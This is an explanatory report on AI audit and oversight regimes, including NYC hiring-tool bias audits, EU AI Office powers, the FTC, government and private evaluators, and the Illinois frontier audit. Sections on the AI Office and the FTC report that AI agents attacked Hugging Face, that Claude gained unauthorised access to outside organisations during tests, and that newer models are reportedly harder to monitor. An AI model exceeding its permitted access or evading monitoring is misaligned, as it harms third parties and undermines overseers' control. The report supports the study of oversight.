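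Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants do not state their sex or race. The rule lets the auditor leave these people out of the calculation as long as the summary gives their number. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 68 of 200 women, along with 5 of 50 people who did not state their sex. Without those 50, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.85. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73, and if all 50 were men, it would be 1.00. The researchers found that tools with acceptable published results could often fall below four-fifths once they allowed for the missing people.

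Audits also often combine data that readers cannot separate. The rule allows an employer to rely on an audit of several employers' data if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the retailer adds its 400 applicants to a pool in which other employers selected 7,920 of 19,800 men and 7,524 of 19,800 women. The ratio for the whole pool is 0.95, and the retailer can post that figure on its website even though its own ratio is 0.70.

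Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of test data, meaning data from anything other than real use of the tool. The rule permits test data only if there are too few real results for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain where the data came from. A new tool may have no other data, but test applicants may differ from the people who actually apply. The research institute Data & Society, in its comment on the draft rule, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, describes the law's purpose as making employers account for how their tools treat the actual population of job seekers.

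The fourth criticism is that the measures do not match how employers use the tools. For example, an audit may compare the share of each group that scores above the median, when the employer's real cut-off is far higher.

### Why a missing report proves little

In the law's first months, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

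The study does not show that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a visible report were breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software, may give it too little weight for the law to apply, or may have posted its report somewhere the students did not look. An employer using a covered tool would be in violation, however, if it had no report posted because it had never heard of the law, was waiting for an auditor, or had decided to keep bad results private. A missing notice could also mean that the employer sends notices by email or post.

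Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If 20 did, the 18 reports would mean that 90 per cent of them had complied with the duty to publish. If 200 did, the figure would be 9 per cent.

The uncertainty arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the test for coverage depends on their internal procedures. The retailer can write in its hiring policy that recruiters give the score no more weight than their own reading of a CV. But a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 300 applications may follow the score anyway, and applicants would not know.

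Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. A published ratio of 0.70 could help someone sue for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues point out that such a case can cost much more than the city's penalties. The study collected 13 different audit reports with 386 impact ratios. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 per cent were above 0.80, while a fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The high ratios may mean that most tools treat groups similarly, but they may also mean that employers with worse results did not publish them.

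### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read their procedures, made test complaints and repeated some of DCWP's own checks. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that complaints did not reach it. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Applicants also rarely know that a tool assessed them.

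DCWP also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

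These are counts of potential violations, and one company could have several, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. It therefore included only companies that had at least tried to comply, and it can't show how many others needed an audit. The comparison is still damaging for DCWP, because it missed problems in documents that anyone could read.

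The Comptroller also found that DCWP has the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it. This corrects the earlier research by Wright and colleagues, which describes the law as giving DCWP no such power. An official could therefore ask the retailer how its recruiters use the score and watch a demonstration, which may reveal information that a student could not get.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, since an agency that seldom looks for violations will have little evidence of them. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to handle complaints better, track the yearly audits, consult the technology office and use interviews and demonstrations in its investigations.

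The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may still look at some of them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stronger enforcement, but the department still relies on complaints to find violations, which is the main weakness in its enforcement.

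### What the city has done since

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been DCWP's commissioner since January 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and it now has a Research and Analytics Division, which could help with the technical work the Comptroller found lacking. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make a list of the automated hiring tools they use.

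Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes the agency's first cases under Levine, none of which involved a biased or unaudited hiring tool. They included action against delivery apps over couriers' pay and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out a strategy on AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would be an obvious one to enforce first.

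New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees, but it does not change what private employers have to audit or publish.

### Is the audit too narrow?

The audit's main attraction is its simplicity. An auditor needs only a count of applicants and results by group, so a vendor does not have to reveal its code. The calculation follows long-standing federal guidelines that employers' lawyers already know. Every summary should contain the same figures, and a vendor whose ratios are worse than a competitor's has a reason to improve its tool. A broader audit would cost more and depend more on the auditor's judgement, which might make it easier for a lenient auditor to approve a bad tool.

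But the law covers only sex and race, so even a flawless audit will not reveal discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces the law's limited scope partly to industry lobbying.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool makes good decisions. One submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objects that nobody can judge bias without considering whether the scores are valid, meaning that they measure what the job requires. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, which 40 per cent of the male applicants and 28 per cent of the female applicants have. A tool that selects exactly the applicants with licences would make no mistakes but have an impact ratio of 0.70, while a useless tool that picks applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00.

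An audit of one tool can also miss bias elsewhere in the hiring process. An advertisement may reach mostly men before the tool screens anyone, and a manager may later favour men at the interview. A good ratio may give false reassurance, especially since some news outlets reported in 2023 that the law required companies to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias.

These are good reasons to add age, disability and evidence of validity to the audit, but weaker reasons to abandon the ratios, which at least give outsiders something to question. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices instead of bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Applicants there will learn more about the data a tool uses but may learn nothing about how it treats different groups.

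A broader audit would achieve little while employers can exempt themselves without telling anyone. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, so that researchers don't have to search for them and old results don't disappear. The city could also require any employer that uses hiring software but considers itself exempt to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the software's result. DCWP could then check a sample of the statements against what recruiters do.

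## Checks by regulators, outside evaluators and certifiers

No single body oversees the ethics of companies' AI. New York City's consumer agency can ask a retailer how it uses its hiring tool, but has no authority over the tool's underlying model. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but national authorities will supervise most hiring tools in Europe. Private evaluators know some of the most advanced models well, but they need the developer's permission to examine them before release.

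| Who checks | What they can demand | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to general-purpose models | Order changes, impose fines or take a model off the market |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | The filings that the frontier laws require | Pass the matter to the attorney general, who can sue |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Sue or settle over unfair or deceptive practices |
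| US and UK government testers | Nothing | Tell the developer and the government |
| Private evaluators | Nothing | Publish what their agreement allows |
| Certifiers | Evidence of procedures, once a company applies | Refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Rating organisations | Nothing | Publish a grade |

### What the EU AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order its provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. Wilson Sonsini warns that a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately.

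Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, officials can request access to a model's source code, its weights, the computers that host it, and a way to inspect and change the system while it runs. They can ask for more access than the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what they did, because the provider might otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

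The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contract with a provider over at least the previous twelve months. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI in July 2026, so the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing METR to test any provider's model in the following year. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, that would exclude most experienced evaluators, because they usually work under contract to developers.

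The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it imposes a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, even before it opens proceedings. It must not publish trade secrets, so the public may learn much less from an evaluation than the Commission does.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short official explanation, describes the office's "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The dialogues let officials learn how a provider works without a legal dispute. But they take place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed anything as a result.

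### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

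The office then concentrated on OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which had disclosed that its Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

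On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives both accounts. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had pointed out that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this remark new in connection with specific incidents. By early December, the Commission had not issued any fines or recalled any models under these powers.

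An investigation would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers told the press that both incidents fell within this exemption, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The lawyers' argument is strong for the unreleased research model behind most of OpenAI's agents, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. If the lawyers are right about both companies, Europe's strongest regulator has little power over dangers that arise during research and testing.

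The office also needs enough staff to use its powers. In the months before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a model, which allows the office to request information and begin an evaluation, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. People who work with AI providers can also report possible violations through the office's confidential online whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

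Uuk summarises a November letter to EU leaders from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wrote that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verifying these claims is probably the AI Office's most important task, because a provider that understates its computing power can avoid the duties on systemic risk altogether.

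### State agencies and the Federal Trade Commission

American state agencies mainly read what developers send them. California's emergency office receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, but SB 53 does not let it test a model to check whether a summary is accurate. The attorney general can investigate further. New York's office may be the most useful of the three because it can write new reporting rules.

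The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had begun the inquiry in the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

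A deception case depends on what a company told its customers. If the retailer's AI supplier advertised its model as tested for bias but had never tested it, the FTC could act without any AI-specific law. If the supplier had made no such claim, the FTC would need to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. Unfairness is usually harder to prove, so a cautious company may decide to make fewer claims.

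The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can insist on outside assessments as part of a settlement. Facebook agreed in 2011 to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, which Facebook had hired to do the assessment, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook's users.

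### Testing by governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory approval of models. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation.

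Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack, but they have less to offer on ordinary ethical questions. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Neither body can stop a release, and readers often depend on the developer to learn the bodies' findings. For instance, OpenAI reported both bodies' findings on GPT-5.3-Codex in its own system card.

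### Is the American "voluntary framework" a licence?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order describes the framework as voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

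Critics think that developers need permission anyway. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) cites two events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Later in June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A developer that has seen a rival lose its main product within days of launch has a strong reason to ask permission before releasing its own. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

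Both events took place before the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, so they show how much pressure the government can apply but not how the framework works. The legal basis for that pressure is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export rules "a strained fit" for restricting a model, so a developer that went to court might win. But developers have little incentive to sue if they need the government's goodwill for their next release.

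A more basic weakness of the framework as a check on AI companies is that officials have not published it, and in November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. In a normal licensing system, applicants can read the criteria in advance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and that a report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently prompted it. Customers therefore cannot judge whether a model is safe by whether the government allowed or blocked it.

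### How private evaluators get access

A private evaluator has to negotiate with the developer for access. It may want the model weeks before release, a version with the safeguards switched off, the model's full written reasoning, and interviews with the people who trained it. The developer can agree to all of these or offer only the version that customers will use. If the evaluator finds nothing dangerous because that version refuses to answer, it has learned something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do if somebody removed them.

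Financial ties can influence an evaluation even when the evaluator charges no fee. Some evaluators charge developers, while others accept only free computing credits, as METR did for its Hugging Face investigation. Both kinds need the developer to invite them back. An evaluator with income from donors or governments can survive financially without one client's goodwill, but it still loses the access that makes its work valuable.

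The agreement also determines what the evaluator may publish. Developers have good reasons to remove trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker, but they can also remove embarrassing findings without readers knowing. A better agreement limits removals to listed subjects and lets the evaluator state where the developer removed material and whether the removals affected the conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI let METR do this.

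### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also rely on company employees to explain what they are examining. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact and that he and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

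OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, in violation of its policies, and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

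The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting work, and its IT staff did not complete her request to remove that access. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

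In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The accounts of Korbak's dismissal may be compatible, since he could have broken a rule on confidential material while doing his job in good faith. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing its rules on what staff may share with evaluators, without discussing any individual. Whoever is right, other engineers who are unsure of the rules will probably tell the next evaluator less. SB 53's whistleblower provisions would offer them little help, because they do not protect reports to outside evaluators.

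### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company can hire a certifier to confirm that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI described earlier. The certifier normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the written procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter checks every year. The International Organization for Standardization, which helped write the standard, does not issue certificates.

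A customer can infer from a certificate that, when the certifier visited, the company had assigned responsibility for AI, assessed the impact of its systems and audited its own procedures. This is useful when choosing a supplier, because a company without such procedures is unlikely to notice its mistakes. Every certificate has a scope, which may cover only one division or a few products, so a customer first needs to check whether it includes the product on offer.

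The standard covers procedures rather than results, so the certificate does not show that any model is accurate, fair or safe. A company whose hiring tool selects women at 70 per cent of the rate for men could keep using it and remain certified. Certification also does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act.

### The AI Safety Index

Rating organisations can grade a company without its permission, using what it has published. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Experts then judged how good the companies' practices were, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what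 companies disclose.

Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and kept the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
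| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed repeating its C+ from the previous edition by only 0.02 points, so one slightly more generous reviewer could have changed its grade. The large gap between the top three and the bottom three is more informative, although part of it exists because some companies didn't answer the survey. The five that did took the first five places, and answering was itself one of the indicators.

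Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to sign and still test its models well, so this indicator measures agreement with a campaign as much as safety. Existential safety also has its own grade, and no company scored above D+. The grades for current harms are more relevant to readers who care mainly about privacy or present-day harm, and they ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for xAI and Mistral.

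The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the grades. They found that even the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. They also advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They praised OpenAI's outside testing, but their evidence ended five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

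### Five questions about any outside check

Suppose an AI company tells the retailer that independent experts have examined its model. The retailer can ask for the experts' report and look for the answers to five questions:

1. **Access.** Which version did they examine, for how long, and who chose the material? If the company selected the documents, the experts may have seen only its best work. The retailer should also ask whether they tested the model on job applications, since a good result on cyberattacks says nothing about hiring.
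2. **Independence.** Who chose and paid them, and do they hope for more work from the company? A paid expert can be honest, but the report should disclose the payment.
3. **Competence.** Have they done this kind of test before, and do they describe it well enough for someone else to repeat it? A specialist in biological weapons may know nothing about employment discrimination.
4. **Freedom to publish.** Could the company edit the report or prevent its release? An earlier report in which the same experts criticised a client is good evidence that they can publish bad news.
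5. **Consequence.** What happens if the model fails? The AI Office can order changes, while a private evaluator may have to rely on publicity. The retailer can create a consequence of its own by writing into the contract that it may stop paying if the model fails an agreed test and the supplier does not repair it within 30 days.

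## How audit and reporting duties compare, enacted and proposed

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they keep their own safety promises. It is the first American state to require this. The auditor will not have to judge whether the promises are strong enough, so advocates of more AI oversight disagree about how useful the audit will be.

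### Five kinds of duty compared

The table applies seven questions to the main duties that legislators have already enacted.

| | California and New York frontier laws | Illinois audit | New York City hiring audit | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | EU Digital Services Act audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Employers and employment agencies | Providers of the most advanced models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
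| What triggers it? | A release, an incident or a regular deadline | Each year from 2028 | Use of a covered hiring tool | A model that crosses the threshold, or a Commission decision | Each year |
| What does it cover? | Catastrophic risk | The framework, related reports and internal controls | Results by sex and race | Systemic risk | The act's duties on content, users and systemic risk |
| Whose standard applies? | The developer's own | The developer's own, on ten required topics | The city's formula, with no pass mark | The law's | The law's |
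| Who checks? | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor the employer or vendor hires | The provider, and the AI Office if it chooses | An auditor the platform hires |
| Who sees the result? | The public sees redacted reports, and the state also gets confidential summaries | The public and the state see a redacted report | The public sees a summary | Mainly the AI Office | The public sees an edited report, and regulators see all of it |
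| What follows a bad result? | A possible fine if the developer broke its framework | The same | Nothing under this law, though applicants may sue under others | Orders, fines or removal from the market | A written response within a month, and possibly a fine |

How a company can prepare for an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. A frontier developer in Illinois can make its audit easier by promising less, because it writes most of the rules the auditor will apply, while a platform audited under the Digital Services Act can't, because the law sets its duties. Under the New York City law, the retailer with the hiring tool has no say in how the auditor calculates its ratio, but it can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. That law is also the only one of the five that binds a business for using AI that someone else made.

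The AI Act does not require an outside evaluation of a model, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS. The code exempts providers whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

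### The Illinois audit in detail

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the confidential risk summaries and the ban on false statements. The rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would look at the company's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but would not have to check whether the company reported a particular incident within 72 hours. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act, as does *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), but this is broader than the wording supports.

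The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not need a licence or state approval. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. No agreed standards exist yet for auditing a frontier AI framework, so the first auditors will have to choose many of their own methods.

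**Independence.** The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It can pay for the work, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether consulting fees or free computing credits, like those METR used in its investigation of OpenAI, do. The same auditor can serve for any number of years.

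The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for model weights or details of weapons tests, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later what a document said.

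**The report.** The Illinois General Assembly lists what the auditor must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations on how to improve compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
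- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have;
- the methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer has 30 days to put a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It can redact the report on the same grounds, such as trade secrets and security, that apply to its other published documents. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, which is longer than it must keep those other documents.

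The 30 days start when the report arrives, and the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029.

No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. But in a routine year, the developer decides which parts of the audit its regulator can read.

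Under the penalty section of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, failing to have the audit done or to comply with the framework breaks the law, but receiving an unfavourable report does not. The attorney general could use the auditor's findings as evidence when suing over either violation. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators.

### What audits of large platforms have shown

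The EU's Digital Services Act is the best guide to how the Illinois audit might work, although it covers online platforms, not AI models. Each very large platform or search engine, such as TikTok or Google Search, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks how the service handles illegal content, whether it explains its decisions to users, and how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, including those its recommendation algorithms create.

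The EU's rules on auditor independence are stricter than those in Illinois. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform sends the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and has three months to publish a version without confidential information.

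Auditors give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Many of the overall opinions were negative, even where the auditor thought the platform had complied with most of its duties. This is encouraging because it shows that an auditor will sometimes publicly fail the company that pays it. But readers learn little from the overall opinion, since a missing database entry can produce the same verdict as a serious failure to protect children. They have to look at the conclusions on each duty.

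The audits were weaker on the most important questions. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors also had no agreed measure of how far a platform must reduce a systemic risk, so they could more easily check whether the platform had followed a sensible process than whether its users were safer.

Enforcement has not depended on the audits so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act, but it had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. The audits may have led platforms to fix faults before a regulator noticed them, but there is no good evidence yet on how often this happens.

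### What earlier proposals would have required

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit. Because reasonable care would have been a legal duty, the auditor would have had to look beyond the company's own document. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. According to experts cited by CSIS, even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

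Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law on only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still covers only models above a computing threshold, so his objection does not explain the new law very well. SB 53 dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the rules for computing providers, all of which the industry had reason to dislike. Legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

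In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned large developers from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The signed version dropped the ban, and developers now have to explain how they decide whether to release a model.

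New York also dropped an audit requirement much like Illinois's. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state initially passed the requirement but negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence. CSIS also reports fierce opposition to the audit, and treats its removal as a sign that such requirements are fragile when the industry objects. The final law dropped whistleblower protections too. The versions are easy to confuse. Levi and colleagues, for example, still attribute a $100 million computing-cost threshold and a 100-person casualty threshold to the New York law, although the final text has neither.

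**Colorado's 2024 act.** Colorado instead targeted discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Most deployers would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The retailer would have recorded its hiring tool's purpose, data, performance, known risks of discrimination and monitoring plans. The public would not have seen the assessment, but the attorney general could have demanded it.

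Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations about its effect on the industry and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Companies had objected to the cost and the risk of liability, and President Trump had criticised the act by name in a December 2025 executive order. The replacement, SB 26-189, focuses on informing people affected by these decisions. An applicant may learn that the retailer used a tool, but the retailer no longer has to study in advance whom the tool might harm.

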